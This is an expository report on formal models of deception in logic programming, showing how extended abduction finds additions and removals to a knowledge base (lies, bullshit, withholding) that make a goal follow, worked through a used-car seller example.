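# Deception as belief revision: altering a logic-program knowledge base so that a chosen goal follows

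## Beliefs written as a logic program

Some artificial intelligence research treats deception as a search problem. Researchers write an agent's beliefs as a logic program, a list of facts and if-then rules with an exact definition of what follows from them. They then choose a conclusion that somebody wants and ask what the agent would have to add to its beliefs, or delete from them, for that conclusion to follow. Sakama's *Dishonest Reasoning by Abduction* describes lying, bullshitting and withholding information this way, using a kind of search called extended abduction. The deceiver is the agent that plans the change, and the target is the agent whose beliefs the deceiver hopes to affect.

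An agent's knowledge base is the logic program that represents its beliefs. One practical advantage of this format is that software already exists to compute the consequences of such programs. In *A Logical Formulation for Negotiation Among Dishonest Agents*, Sakama, Son and Pontelli (2011) cite this as a strength of their model, in which a camera seller and a customer bargain and both sometimes misstate things.

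A smaller example, invented for this report, shows how the programs work. A seller believes that her used car has had an accident and that no garage has serviced it, and she wants somebody to buy it.

### Facts, rules and constraints

A rule has the form `head ← body`, and reads "the head holds if the body holds". Its building blocks are literals: a literal is a simple statement such as `serviced`, or the negation of one, `¬serviced`. Sakama and Inoue, in *An abductive framework for computing knowledge base updates*, give the general shape as

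L₁; … ; Lₗ ← Lₗ₊₁, … , Lₘ, not Lₘ₊₁, … , not Lₙ

where the semicolons mean "or", the commas mean "and", and `not` is a second sort of negation with its own meaning. The car example never needs more than one literal in a head, so the semicolons can drop out.

A fact is a rule with an empty body. An answer set is a set of literals that a program supports as one coherent picture of the world. The one-line program `serviced` is a single fact, and its only answer set is {serviced}. The one-line program `reliable ← serviced` has the empty set as its answer set, because `reliable` follows only if `serviced` holds, and the program has no rule for deriving `serviced`. A program containing both lines has the answer set {serviced, reliable}.

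Rules apply in one direction only. A program consisting of `reliable ← serviced` and `¬reliable` has the answer set {¬reliable}. It does not derive `¬serviced`, which would follow in ordinary logic.

A constraint is a rule with an empty head, and it excludes pictures of the world (answer sets). In the camera seller's program, `← high, low` excludes any in which the price is both high and low, and `← not sale` excludes any without a sale. A constraint cannot support a conclusion. A program whose only line is `← not sale` has no answer set, because the constraint requires a sale and no rule provides one. The camera seller's full program has other rules that do. A deceiver who adds a constraint requiring a conclusion therefore also needs rules that support it.

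### Two kinds of "not"

Negation as failure, written `not p`, holds when nothing supports p. The one-line program `buy ← not accident` has the answer set {buy} because no line supports `accident`. Strong negation, written `¬p`, means that p is explicitly false, and it needs its own support. The one-line program `buy ← ¬accident` has only the empty answer set because no line establishes that there was no accident. In lecture slides from TU Dresden, `¬a` holds when ¬a is in the answer set, and `not a` holds when a is not in it.

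The two rules describe very different buyers. A buyer who reasons by `buy ← not accident` goes ahead unless she hears of an accident, while one who reasons by `buy ← ¬accident` waits until something establishes that there was none. Keeping quiet about an accident can therefore work on the first buyer but has no effect on the second.

Under answer set semantics, `¬p` implies `not p`, because a consistent set that contains `¬p` cannot also contain `p`. In *The Role of Abduction in Logic Programming*, Kakas, Kowalski and Toni give the example of a traveller with the fact `¬drivers_strike` and the rule `take_bus ← not drivers_strike`, who can conclude that she should take the bus. The reverse inference fails, since a lack of support for a strike does not prove that the drivers are working. Kakas and colleagues also note that when someone translates an ordinary "not" into a program, it is often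 unclear which of the two negations to write. A deceiver who models a target has to make that choice without direct access to the target's beliefs.

### Finding an answer set

For a program without `not`, finding the answer set is mechanical. Start with the facts, apply every rule whose body already holds, and go on until nothing new appears. With `not` there is a circle: which rules apply depends on what is missing from the set, and what is missing depends on which rules apply. Gelfond and Lifschitz, in *The Stable Model Semantics for Logic Programming*, broke the circle in 1988 by guessing first and checking afterwards. The check goes as follows:

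1. Guess a set S.
2. Delete every rule whose body contains `not p` for some p in S.
3. In the rules that remain, strike out the `not` parts.
4. Compute the smallest set that satisfies what is left. If it equals S, then S is an answer set.

In the earlier example, `buy ← not accident`, the guess {buy} does not contain `accident`, so the rule stays, and removing its `not` part leaves the fact `buy`. The smallest set is then {buy}, which matches the guess. The guess {accident} fails because step 2 deletes the only rule, so the result is the empty set.

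Gelfond and Lifschitz describe stable models, in a phrase from the logician Robert Moore, as "possible sets of beliefs that a rational agent might hold" given the program as premises. If the agent uses such a set to simplify her premises, the simplified premises yield exactly the same set. Their 1988 definition covers only negation as failure. A later extension added strong negation, which Kakas and colleagues explain by treating `¬serviced` as a new atom, say `unserviced`, running the same check, and keeping only the results that never contain both an atom and its opposite.

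For some programs no guess passes the check, and for others more than one does. The standard example of the first kind is the one-line program `p ← not p`, where guessing the empty set yields {p} and guessing {p} yields the empty set. An example of the second is the pair `p ← not q` and `q ← not p`, which has two answer sets, {p} and {q}. Gelfond and Lifschitz held that their semantics did not cover either kind of program. Sakama and Inoue, like most later writers, allow a program to have no answer set, one or several.

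A program can have several answer sets, so "follows from" needs a definition. A consistent program entails a literal if the literal is in every one of its answer sets, so the pair with answer sets {p} and {q} entails neither p nor q. Sakama and Inoue also study a weaker standard, under which a literal need only hold in some answer set. The weaker standard is risky for a deceiver because the target may settle on a different answer set that lacks the literal.

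The word "consistent" in that definition prevents programs with no consistent answer set from entailing every literal. Consider the program made of the two facts `p` and `¬p`. Any set that satisfies it must contain both, and the definition then requires the set to include every literal in the language. This inconsistent set is the program's only answer set. If such a program could entail literals, a deceiver could derive a sale by contradicting herself about the tyres, but she would also derive the refusal of the sale. A program with no answer sets would also entail every literal, because the condition that a literal belong to all of the program's answer sets is trivially met when there are none.

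### Conclusions that disappear

Reasoning in logic programs with `not` is nonmonotonic, meaning that a new premise can remove an old conclusion, which never happens in ordinary deductive logic. Adding the fact `accident` to the program `buy ← not accident` changes the answer set from {buy} to {accident}. `buy` no longer follows, although the rule is still there and nobody asserted `¬buy`.

Everyday reasoning often draws conclusions that new information can overturn. Kakas and colleagues use the familiar example of Tweety, who is presumed to fly because she is a bird, until we learn that she is a penguin. Sakama and Inoue's version explains observations by removing facts as well as by adding them. In their program, a bird flies if nothing shows it to be abnormal, and a broken wing makes a bird abnormal. Tweety and Opus are birds, and Tweety has a broken wing. If someone then sees Tweety fly,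 no added fact about her wing can explain it, but deleting the fact that it is broken does. If Opus turns out not to fly, adding the fact that Opus has a broken wing explains it.

Deleting information from the program can therefore create a conclusion, and adding information can remove one, so a search for a deceptive change has to consider both. This is also why withholding information can be as effective as inventing it.

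### The seller's program

The seller's knowledge base, K, has four lines:

```
buy ← reliable, not accident
reliable ← serviced
accident
¬serviced
```

The top line is her theory that a customer will buy the car if it is reliable and nothing supports the claim that it has been in an accident. The second is the rule that a serviced car is reliable. The remaining two lines are her beliefs about this car.

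We can find the answer set by guessing {accident, ¬serviced} and checking the guess. We delete the `buy` rule because its body contains `not accident` and `accident` is in the guess. No other line contains `not`, so `reliable ← serviced` and the two facts remain. The smallest set that satisfies them contains only the facts, `accident` and `¬serviced`. It doesn't contain `reliable`, because that rule needs `serviced`, which can't be derived. This set matches the guess, so it is the answer set.

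There is no other answer set. Because `accident` is a fact, it survives the deletions whatever the guess, so every successful guess must contain it. Every such guess deletes the `buy` rule and leaves the same three lines, with the same smallest set. The seller would like {accident, ¬serviced, reliable, buy}, but that guess also contains `accident`, so the check returns only `accident` and `¬serviced`, and the guess fails.

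So K does not entail `buy`, because `accident` blocks the rule and nothing supports `reliable`. Deleting `accident` alone would leave the answer set {¬serviced}, which does not contain `buy`. The fact `¬serviced` matters when somebody tries to add `serviced`, since the program would then contain a literal and its negation and have no consistent answer set. Removing `¬serviced` would still leave `reliable` unsupported.

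K does not contain `¬buy` either. The seller's beliefs do not support a sale, which is weaker than believing that the buyer will refuse.

K puts the seller's beliefs about the car and her beliefs about how a buyer reasons in a single list, a simplification that philosophers of lying would notice. In *A Formal Account of Dishonesty*, Sakama, Caminada and Herzig (2014) argue that a theory of dishonesty needs separate operators for what an agent believes, intends and communicates, because a dishonest speaker's words may contradict her beliefs. In their example, a salesperson wants a customer to buy a product, thinks the customer will do so if it is of high quality, believes that it is not, and claims that it is. A plain program like K can represent the parts of this example, but it has no notation for whose belief is whose, so somebody has to keep track of that outside the program.

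### What to call the changes

A lie is an assertion that the speaker believes to be false. Bullshit, a term these researchers take from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, is an assertion made when the speaker believes neither it nor its negation. Withholding is leaving out something one believes so that another agent does not use it. Belief revision is changing one's beliefs to take in new information while staying consistent.

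Sakama and colleagues describe a camera seller who praises one camera without knowing anything about its quality, which is bullshit, and praises another that he knows to be poor, which is a lie. *A Formal Account of Dishonesty* gives the example of a job applicant who does not mention a criminal record, which is withholding. All of these definitions depend on the speaker's beliefs, not on the facts. If the car seller tells a buyer that a garage serviced the car, she lies, even if a previous owner did have it serviced and never told her.

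### Change from evidence and change from a goal

In *Belief Revision of Logic Programs under Answer Set Semantics*, Delgrande, Schaub and colleagues describe the standard belief revision problem, in which an agent has a knowledge base, receives a new statement, and must incorporate it consistently. There is little to decide unless the statement conflicts with what the agent already believes. In that case, the agent must give up some old beliefs before adding the new one, and a body of theory with its own postulates deals with how it should do so.

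Suppose a garage sends the seller a stamped record showing that it serviced the car. She adds `serviced`, which contradicts `¬serviced`, and drops the older belief because she trusts the record. Her answer set becomes {accident, serviced, reliable}. A sale still does not follow. She revised her beliefs to accommodate the new information, without trying to make any particular conclusion follow.

Goal-driven change starts with a conclusion and works back to beliefs that would produce it. Database researchers have long studied a version without deception, called a view update, in which a user asks to change a fact that the database derives from other entries. Kakas and colleagues give the example of a family database that records John as Mary's father and Jane as her mother, and derives that two people are siblings if they share a parent. A user asks it to make Mary and Bob siblings. The database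 cannot store that directly, so it must enter John as Bob's father or Jane as Bob's mother, and the request gives no reason to prefer either. If the user also enters Sue as Bob's mother, only the option with John remains, because the constraints allow one mother per person.

Sakama and Inoue show that one formal framework covers both sorts of change. Someone who sees Tweety fly and deletes the belief that Tweety's wing is broken is looking for beliefs that explain an observation. If `buy` replaces the observation, the same search looks for beliefs that would bring about a sale. Using one framework for both is convenient for computation but slightly unsettling as an account of reasoning, because the formulas do not distinguish a conclusion based on what the agent saw from one based on what she wants.

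If the seller believed the program that such a search returned, she would be engaging in wishful thinking. When she deceives, she still believes K and uses the altered program to describe what, according to her theory of buyers, a buyer would have to believe before he took the car.

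## Finding the changes that make a goal follow

K does not entail `buy`, and the seller wants a program that does. She first has to decide which facts or rules the search may add or remove. These are the hypotheses, or abducibles, and everything else in K stays fixed. Her first list is `serviced`, `¬serviced` and `accident`.

### Abduction that only adds

Abduction is reasoning from a conclusion back to something that would account for it. *Improving Adherence to Heart Failure Management Guidelines via Abductive Reasoning* (2017) gives the basic pattern: from the rule "if P then Q" and the observation Q, one surmises P. For logic programs, ordinary abduction starts from a knowledge base K, a goal G and a list of hypotheses, and looks for a set E of hypotheses such that

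K ∪ E entails G, and K ∪ E is consistent

where K ∪ E is K with the members of E added.

Sometimes adding facts is enough. If the seller had no beliefs about this particular car, her program would consist of its two rules, and adding `serviced` would give the answer set {serviced, reliable, buy}. Her real program also contains `accident` and `¬serviced`, so adding `serviced` produces a contradiction. Even without the contradiction, ordinary abduction could not make `buy` follow, because the `buy` rule needs `not accident`, and no added fact can make that condition hold while `accident` is in the program.

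Programs with `not` are nonmonotonic, so the seller may have to remove a fact to make the goal follow. Ordinary abduction cannot remove facts.

### Adding and removing

Inoue and Sakama (1995), in *Abductive Framework for Nonmonotonic Theory Change*, proposed a form of abduction for such programs, which they called extended abduction. It looks for a change (E, F), where E is the set of things to add and F the set of things to remove. In the version that Sakama and Inoue later used for knowledge base updates, a change explains G if it meets three conditions:

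1. (K ∖ F) ∪ E entails G.
2. (K ∖ F) ∪ E is consistent.
3. Every member of E is a hypothesis that K lacks, and every member of F is a hypothesis that K contains.

(K ∖ F) ∪ E is K with F removed and E added. The third condition excludes changes that have no effect, such as adding a fact that is already in K, and ensures that E and F have no elements in common. When F is empty, the definition reduces to ordinary abduction. *Abduction and Dialogical Proof in Argumentation and Logic Programming* (2014) uses the same idea but writes the pair as (Δ⁺, Δ⁻).

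Sakama and Inoue point out that removing a fact and adding its negation have different effects once a program can contain explicit negative facts. Some earlier methods for updating databases recorded the deletion of a fact A by inserting ¬A. In the car example, removing `accident` leaves the program with no information about accidents, which is all that `not accident` requires. If the seller's theory of buyers were `buy ← reliable, ¬accident`, she would also have to add `¬accident`, and the search could find that change only if `¬accident` were on her list.

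### Every answer set, or only some

The first condition uses "entails" in the strict sense, so G has to be in every answer set of the altered program. Sakama and Inoue call a change that achieves this a skeptical explanation. A change that puts G in at least one answer set is a credulous explanation. Every skeptical explanation is also a credulous one, but the reverse fails, as a three-line program of theirs demonstrates:

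```
p ; q ← a
¬q ← not b
b
```

The hypotheses are `a` and `b`, and the goal is `p`. Adding `a` produces two answer sets, {a, b, p} and {a, b, q}, so this change is only a credulous explanation of `p`. Also removing `b`, which does not itself support `p`, makes `¬q` hold. This excludes `q` and leaves {a, ¬q, p} as the only answer set, so the combined change is a skeptical explanation.

Sometimes the aim is to stop a conclusion G from following. Sakama and Inoue call a change that does this an anti-explanation. A credulous anti-explanation leaves G out of at least one answer set, so the altered program no longer entails G. A skeptical anti-explanation leaves G out of every answer set. Both kinds must leave the program consistent.

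A medical example shows why someone might need the stronger standard. Inoue, Sakama and Wiese (2011), in *Confidentiality-Preserving Data Publishing for Credulous Users by Extended Abduction*, consider a knowledge base that its owner wants to publish without disclosing who has AIDS. It records that Mary has AIDS and that Pete takes the medicine Medi1. It also has a rule that a patient who takes Medi1, and is not recorded as taking Medi2, has AIDS or flu. Pete has AIDS in one of the two answer sets and flu in the other.

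The program does not entail that Pete has AIDS, so the weaker standard would require no change for him. But the authors assume that readers will accept anything that holds in some answer set, including that Pete has AIDS, so the publisher needs a skeptical anti-explanation. The publisher must delete the entry about Mary. For Pete, the publisher can delete the record of his Medi1, delete the rule, or insert a false record that he takes Medi2. All three satisfy the definition equally well, but only the last puts a falsehood into the published data.

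### Minimal changes

If a change works, a larger one often works too. For example, the seller could add that the car is red, and the sale would still follow. Sakama and Inoue therefore single out minimal changes. A change (E, F) that explains G is minimal if no other change (E′, F′) that explains G has E′ contained in E and F′ contained in F. This definition compares changes by inclusion rather than by number of steps, so a three-step change and a two-step change can both be minimal if neither contains the other.

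Belief revision researchers have their own reasons for wanting small changes. Delhibabu (2015), in *Dynamics of Belief*, explains that information is usually hard to obtain, so an agent should not discard it without a serious reason. In his example, a user of a database of research groups wants to record a new chair for one staff member. An algorithm could grant the request and also delete a colleague's group membership, but no rational person would accept this, because the deleted fact is unrelated to the request.

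A deceiver has a different reason to keep the changes few. Each claim she adds is one more thing a buyer could check, and each fact she removes is one more thing she has to keep from him. The formal definition is the same for either motive.

Whether a change is minimal depends on what the program already contains. Sakama and Inoue describe a program with k rules for the same conclusion, `p ← a₁, b` up to `p ← aₖ, b`, in which all of the `a` facts are present and only `b` is missing. The only minimal change is to add `b`. Some earlier procedures processed the rules before the facts, so they did mostly unnecessary work, computing k separate explanations, {a₁, b} up to {aₖ, b}.

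### The search on K

K contains `¬serviced` and `accident` but not `serviced`. By the third condition, the seller can add only `serviced` and remove only `¬serviced`, `accident`, or both. She can take or skip each of these three steps, so there are eight possible changes, few enough to check by hand.

| Added (E) | Removed (F) | Answer set of the altered program | Does `buy` follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
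| nothing | nothing | {accident, ¬serviced} | no |
| nothing | `¬serviced` | {accident} | no |
| nothing | `accident` | {¬serviced} | no |
| nothing | `¬serviced`, `accident` | the empty set | no |
| `serviced` | nothing | no consistent one | no |
| `serviced` | `¬serviced` | {accident, serviced, reliable} | no |
| `serviced` | `accident` | no consistent one | no |
| `serviced` | `¬serviced`, `accident` | {serviced, reliable, buy} | yes |

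Only the last change works, so it is also the only minimal one: E = {serviced} and F = {¬serviced, accident}. The altered program is

```
buy ← reliable, not accident
reliable ← serviced
serviced
```

We can use the method from the previous section to check that {serviced, reliable, buy} is an answer set. The set does not contain `accident`, so we keep the `buy` rule and remove its `not` part, which leaves `buy ← reliable`. From the fact `serviced`, we can then derive `reliable` and `buy`, which gives the same set we started with.

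The seller needs all three steps. If she removes both facts but does not add `serviced`, the program has two rules and no facts, so nothing follows. If she adds `serviced` and removes `accident` but leaves `¬serviced` in place, the program contains both `serviced` and its negation. The change then fails the second condition, which requires the altered program to be consistent, even though the facts that the `buy` rule needs seem to be present. If she replaces `¬serviced` with `serviced` and leaves `accident` in place, the car is reliable in the resulting answer set, but the `buy` rule is still blocked.

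The difference between "every" and "some" does not arise here, because none of the eight programs has more than one consistent answer set.

### Update programs

Checking every change by hand quickly becomes impractical, because each new hypothesis doubles the number of changes, and twenty hypotheses give more than a million. Sakama and Inoue instead translate the search into a single logic program, which they call an update program. Its answer sets correspond to the possible changes, so ordinary software for computing answer sets can find them.

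The translation starts by taking the hypotheses out of K, which here leaves the two rules. Then it gives every hypothesis a pair of rules that allows it to be either in or out. For `accident` the pair is

```
accident ← not out(accident)
out(accident) ← not accident
```

This pair of rules has the same form as `p ← not q` and `q ← not p`, so it has two answer sets, one in which `accident` holds and one in which `out(accident)` holds. *Improving Adherence to Heart Failure Management Guidelines via Abductive Reasoning* uses the same technique and explains that it works because the hypothesis is true in one answer set and false in the other, so the software has to consider both.

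Finally, the translation adds rules that keep a record of the changes. A hypothesis that K lacked counts as an addition if it holds, and a hypothesis that K contained counts as a removal if it does not hold:

```
add(serviced) ← serviced
drop(¬serviced) ← not ¬serviced
drop(accident) ← not accident
```

The names `out`, `add` and `drop` replace the bars and the plus and minus signs in Sakama and Inoue's notation.

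Three hypotheses give eight combinations of in and out. Two of them fail because they contain both `serviced` and `¬serviced`, so the seller's update program has six answer sets. One of the six contains no `add` or `drop` atom, so it represents changing nothing. It is the answer set of K itself plus the bookkeeping atom `out(serviced)`.

To search for a sale, we add the constraint `← not buy`. The constraint only has to exclude the answer sets without a sale, since the pairs have already generated the candidates. One answer set survives:

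{serviced, reliable, buy, out(¬serviced), out(accident), add(serviced), drop(¬serviced), drop(accident)}

The `add` and `drop` atoms spell out the change, E = {serviced} and F = {¬serviced, accident}.

For programs with several answer sets, this only shows that the goal holds in some answer set of the altered program. To test whether it holds in all of them, Sakama and Inoue add the constraint `← G`, which excludes every answer set containing the goal, to the altered program (K ∖ F) ∪ E. If the result is inconsistent, every consistent answer set of the altered program contained the goal, and the explanation is skeptical. The seller's change passes this test because adding `← buy` to her altered program excludes its only answer set.

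An answer set represents a minimal change if no other answer set's `add` and `drop` atoms form a proper subset of its own. Changes must be tested against the strict standard before the smallest are selected. In the example with `p` and `q`, the smallest change that puts `p` in some answer set is adding `a` alone. That change fails the strict standard, so keeping only the smallest changes before testing would lead to the wrong conclusion that no explanation exists. Sakama and Inoue test first and then look for the smallest change that passes, which adds `a` and removes `b`.

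The same method can find changes that prevent a conclusion. Under the weaker standard, replacing `← not G` with `← G` is enough. The stronger standard requires a new rule. For instance, a rival dealer who wants to keep `buy` out of every answer set can add `no_sale ← not buy` to K, then search for a change that makes `no_sale` follow. One search can also combine several aims. A seller who wanted a sale without haggling could write `goal ← buy, not haggle` and search for `goal`.

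*Computing Extended Abduction Through Transaction Programs* (Inoue and Sakama, 1999) describes an earlier, more restricted method that uses a set of production rules, which are instructions of the form "if this is the case, do that". The method was designed for programs without strong negation, so it would not have applied to K, which contains `¬serviced`.

Irrelevant hypotheses still create extra work. If the seller put `red` on her list, though no rule mentions the car's colour, her update program would have twelve answer sets instead of six, two of which would include a sale. The minimality test discards the one that adds `red`, but only after the software has produced both. *Improving Adherence to Heart Failure Management Guidelines via Abductive Reasoning* warns that the number of answer sets grows exponentially with the number of such hypotheses, and recommends a method that works backwards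 from the goal and leaves them out.

### How hard the search is

Sakama and Inoue also use standard complexity classes to describe how hard these searches can become in the worst case, for finite programs without variables. NP contains the yes-or-no questions for which somebody can check a proposed "yes" in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. In the higher classes Σ₂ᴾ, Σ₃ᴾ and Σ₄ᴾ, checking a proposed "yes" involves further nested searches. The classes co-NP, Π₂ᴾ and Π₃ᴾ are the counterparts of NP, Σ₂ᴾ and Σ₃ᴾ for checking a "no". Each problem in the table is complete for its class, meaning it is at least as hard as any other problem in the class.

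| Question | Some answer set, no "or" in heads | Every answer set, no "or" in heads | Some answer set, "or" allowed | Every answer set, "or" allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does any change work? | NP | Σ₂ᴾ | Σ₂ᴾ | Σ₃ᴾ |
| Is a given hypothesis part of some working change? | NP | Σ₂ᴾ | Σ₂ᴾ | Σ₃ᴾ |
| Is it part of some minimal change? | Σ₂ᴾ | Σ₃ᴾ | Σ₃ᴾ | Σ₄ᴾ |
| Is it part of every working change? | co-NP | Π₂ᴾ | Π₂ᴾ | Π₃ᴾ |

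The pattern reflects how hard it is to check a proposed change. If no rule has "or" in its head, we can quickly verify that a goal holds in some answer set once we are given the change and that answer set. Verifying that the goal holds in every answer set requires a further search to rule out an answer set that lacks it. Verifying that a change is minimal requires ruling out smaller changes that work. Allowing "or" in rule heads adds another level of complexity because it makes even checking that a set is an answer set harder.

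Allowing removals does not increase the computational complexity. Sakama and Inoue reduce extended abduction to ordinary abduction by replacing a removable fact such as `accident` with the rule `accident ← not accident′`, where `accident′` is a new hypothesis. Adding `accident′` then has the effect of removing `accident`. The translation is quick to compute, so the complexity results for ordinary abduction also apply to extended abduction.

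They also report that inserting a derived fact into a knowledge base is generally one complexity level harder than deleting one. This difference comes from the definitions, which require an inserted fact to be in every answer set but a deleted one to be missing from at least one. When the two tasks have matching standards, their complexity is the same, so the result doesn't show that creating a belief is harder than creating a doubt.

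These results describe how the search grows in larger programs, so they are no obstacle for a seller with three hypotheses. They also take the program as given and don't cover how to find out what a buyer believes and how he reasons.

### Choosing the hypotheses

The seller's list allowed her to change whether a garage had serviced the car, but not to claim directly that it was reliable. If she adds `reliable` to the list, the change E = {reliable}, F = {accident} is enough. The altered program keeps `¬serviced`, and its answer set is {¬serviced, reliable, buy}. This is consistent because K has a rule that serviced cars are reliable but no rule that unserviced cars are unreliable.

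An update program cannot find this change yet, because Sakama and Inoue assume that a hypothesis is never the head of a rule with a body, and `reliable` is the head of `reliable ← serviced`. Without this assumption, the rule `add(reliable) ← reliable` would record an addition whenever `reliable` followed from `serviced`, even if nobody had added it. They therefore introduce a new hypothesis, `reliable′`, and the rule `reliable ← reliable′`. Adding `reliable′` then counts as adding `reliable` directly.

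Four hypotheses give sixteen possible changes, and four of these lead to a sale. Two of the four, the new change and the original three-step change, are minimal. The new one is shorter, but both qualify because neither contains the other. They also differ in kind, because the seller believes that `serviced` is false but has no belief about `reliable`.

All four changes remove `accident`. With this list of hypotheses, the seller can vary her story about the car's condition, but she must leave out the accident to get a sale.

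Hypotheses can be rules as well as facts. Sakama and Inoue give each such rule a name, add the name to the rule's body as an extra condition, and let the search switch the name on or off. If the seller's list of hypotheses includes `reliable` and the rule `buy ← reliable`, adding both to K gives the answer set {accident, ¬serviced, reliable, buy} with no removals. In this answer set, the buyer knows about the accident and buys anyway. To bring that about, the seller would have to persuade him that accidents do not matter in a reliable car, rather than hide the accident.

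Minimality also applies to rules. In another of Sakama and Inoue's bird programs, all birds fly, penguins are birds and Tweety is a penguin. The hypotheses are the rule that birds fly and the rule that penguins do not. The minimal change that explains why Tweety does not fly replaces the first rule with the second for Tweety alone. Replacing it for every bird would also explain this, but would change far more than necessary.

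At the other extreme, a list of hypotheses could contain the goal. If `buy` were a hypothesis, the seller could make the goal follow just by adding it, without explaining why anyone would buy the car. Sakama and Inoue exclude this by assuming that the goal is not a hypothesis.

Inoue and colleagues draw up such a list mechanically, by starting from the information they want to protect and tracing the rules backwards to collect every literal it depends on. In K, the same procedure applied to `buy` would collect `reliable` and `accident` from the first rule and `serviced` from the second. It would miss `¬serviced`, which appears in no rule body. With `¬serviced` fixed in the program, adding `serviced` always leads to a contradiction, so the search would return only the change that adds `reliable` and removes `accident`, and not the story about the garage.

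When several minimal changes remain, the definition does not determine which to use. Sakama and colleagues let a program include preferences between hypotheses, and their negotiating agents prefer rules they believe over disinformation. Inoue and Sakama (2002), in *Disjunctive Explanations*, offer a way to avoid choosing, which is to join the alternatives with "or" and add the result to the knowledge base as a single explanation. This suits a database administrator who does not know which explanation is correct. It would be less useful to the seller, who has to tell the buyer something specific.

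### A draft of somebody else's beliefs

The search does not change the seller's own knowledge base, K. The altered program is a draft of what she wants the buyer to believe.

In the confidentiality example, Inoue and colleagues distinguish the original knowledge base from the version the owner publishes, and they acknowledge that the published version can mislead users into believing incorrect information. An owner who inserts a false record that Pete takes Medi2 has no reason to believe the record and still has the original knowledge base.

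They also account for background knowledge that a reader may combine with the published data, such as a rule that people with flu are unable to work. They add this knowledge to the published version before checking what follows. The seller's search has no such step. It works on K, which contains her theory of how buyers reason but not what this buyer already knows. If a neighbour has told him about the accident, then `accident` returns to the altered program, the answer set becomes {accident, serviced, reliable}, and the sale no longer follows.

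This also affects how we should read additions and removals. Adding `serviced` to the draft means that the buyer should come to believe it. Removing `accident` means that he must not hold that belief when he decides, whether he gave it up or never had it. If he has not heard about the accident, the seller may only need to keep quiet. Otherwise, she needs some way to make him abandon the belief, which the formula (K ∖ F) ∪ E does not provide.

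The original program is still needed after the search because it represents what the deceiver believes. Sakama and colleagues define disinformation relative to the belief sets of the original program, which are the consistent answer sets of that program combined with some chosen hypotheses. They add the disinformation to the available hypotheses only after defining it this way. If they had used the altered program instead, the seller's claim that a garage serviced the car would count as honest, because `serviced` is a fact in that program.

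## Which changes are lies, bullshit or withholding

The seller's search returned one change to K, which adds `serviced` and removes `¬serviced` and `accident`. The formula (K ∖ F) ∪ E doesn't show which of these three steps are dishonest, or in what way. To find out, we have to compare each step with what the seller believes.

Sakama represents dishonest reasoning in what he calls logic programs with disinformation. Sakama and colleagues define disinformation precisely in a negotiation model they presented at the same conference, and we can apply that definition to K.

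### What the seller adds

In that definition, disinformation is a pair (L, B) of sets of literals. A literal can go into L, the set of lies, if its negation is in every belief set of the agent's original program. A literal can go into B, the set of bullshit, if neither it nor its negation is in any of those belief sets.

With no hypotheses added, K has one belief set, {accident, ¬serviced}. It contains `¬serviced`, so claiming `serviced` is a lie. It contains neither `reliable` nor `¬reliable`, so claiming either would be bullshit. In the shorter change from the previous section, the seller claims `reliable` directly, so she can get her sale with either a lie about a garage or bullshit about the car's general condition. Agents in the negotiation model would choose the bullshit, because they prefer it to lying.

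If she tells only the garage story, she has told one lie, and the buyer infers `reliable` himself. If she also says that the car is reliable, she adds bullshit to the lie, since her own beliefs don't support that conclusion.

Under the definition, the choice between the two negations matters for the deceiver as well as the target. If K lacked the line `¬serviced`, the seller would have no belief about servicing, and telling the buyer the same thing would be bullshit. In the hospital example from the previous section, the knowledge base has no record that Pete takes Medi2 and no explicit statement that he doesn't, so inserting the record is bullshit by the definition. Inoue and colleagues describe inserted entries of this kind as possibly incorrect. If the hospital treats a missing record as a "no", as many databases do, the insertion is a lie, but the definition gives that result only if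 somebody writes the "no" into the program.

Some claims are formally neither lies nor bullshit. Suppose the seller's program lists `one_owner` as a hypothesis because she is willing to assume, without evidence, that the car has had one owner. She then has two belief sets, {accident, ¬serviced} and {accident, ¬serviced, one_owner}. She can assert `one_owner` without lying or bullshitting because it is in one of her belief sets, and she can also deny it because it isn't in all of them. Most people would call both statements bullshit, but the formal classification depends on which guesses the modeller included as hypotheses.

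We also need to assign labels before adding the constraint `← not buy` to K. Otherwise K has no belief set, and every literal meets both conditions trivially. Even `accident`, which the seller believes, would then count as a lie. One of the small examples in Sakama and colleagues starts from a program with no belief set, so its labels make sense only if we base them on the program's facts.

L and B also contain only literals, so the definition has no label for a rule. The seller could instead persuade the buyer of the rule `buy ← reliable`, which might mislead him as badly as the garage story. A natural extension would be to name the rule and check whether the seller believes what the name stands for. Since K has no entry for it, the rule would count as bullshit.

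### Bullshit without a favourite conclusion

Caminada's *Truth, Lies and Bullshit* gives simpler formulas, which depend on what the speaker knows instead of what she believes. In the standard logic it uses, only true things can be known. If a seller says that a garage serviced the car but wrongly believes that none did, she is lying by the belief-based definition but not by Caminada's formula.

Caminada's account of what liars and bullshitters want is more important for the search model. A liar wants the hearer to believe p, while a bullshitter may do equally well by saying the opposite, provided that he appears knowledgeable. For example, a financial adviser who earns commission has a reason to steer clients towards particular products, by lying to them or misleading them. If the clients pay him by the hour instead, he doesn't care which product they choose, but he has a reason to sound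 better informed than he is.

An abductive search fits the adviser on commission, because it starts from a particular conclusion. It can represent the other adviser only if we change the goal. For a car seller who wants to seem an expert, we could write

```
expert ← says_reliable
expert ← says_unreliable
```

and search for `expert`. Adding either statement would be a minimal change, and the search would have no reason to prefer one of them.

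Caminada also argues that bullshit comes in degrees. Alex says that a bank is close to bankruptcy because it invested in mortgage-backed securities. Bob says the same, but he also knows that the finance minister has promised a rescue and that the state cannot afford one. Bob can defend the claim against an objection that Alex could not answer, so Alex's statement is closer to bullshit. The test based on belief sets does not capture this difference, because both men have the claim in their belief sets and therefore count as honest.

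### What the seller removes

As the search on K showed, the seller removes `accident` because it would block the sale, and `¬serviced` because it would make the program contradict itself.

Removing `accident` is therefore withholding, because the seller believes it and leaves it out so that the buyer will not use it. She removes `¬serviced` only because it would contradict the lie, `serviced`. No rule in K mentions `¬serviced`, so hiding it would gain her nothing if she were not also claiming `serviced`. She does hide her real belief when she tells the garage story, but anyone who tells a lie does that.

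| Step | What the seller believes | Label |
|---|---|---|
| add `serviced` | `¬serviced` | lie |
| remove `¬serviced` | `¬serviced` | none: keeps the story consistent |
| remove `accident` | `accident` | withholding |
| add `reliable` (in the shorter change) | neither `reliable` nor `¬reliable` | bullshit |

### When silence is enough

Withholding the accident works because the buyer's rule contains `not accident`. Suppose that he wants positive evidence instead:

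```
buy ← reliable, ¬accident
reliable ← serviced
accident
¬serviced
```

If the seller makes the same three-step change, the program consists of the two rules and the fact `serviced`. Its answer set is {serviced, reliable}. It doesn't include `buy` because this buyer needs to know whether there was an accident, and the seller's silence leaves that open.

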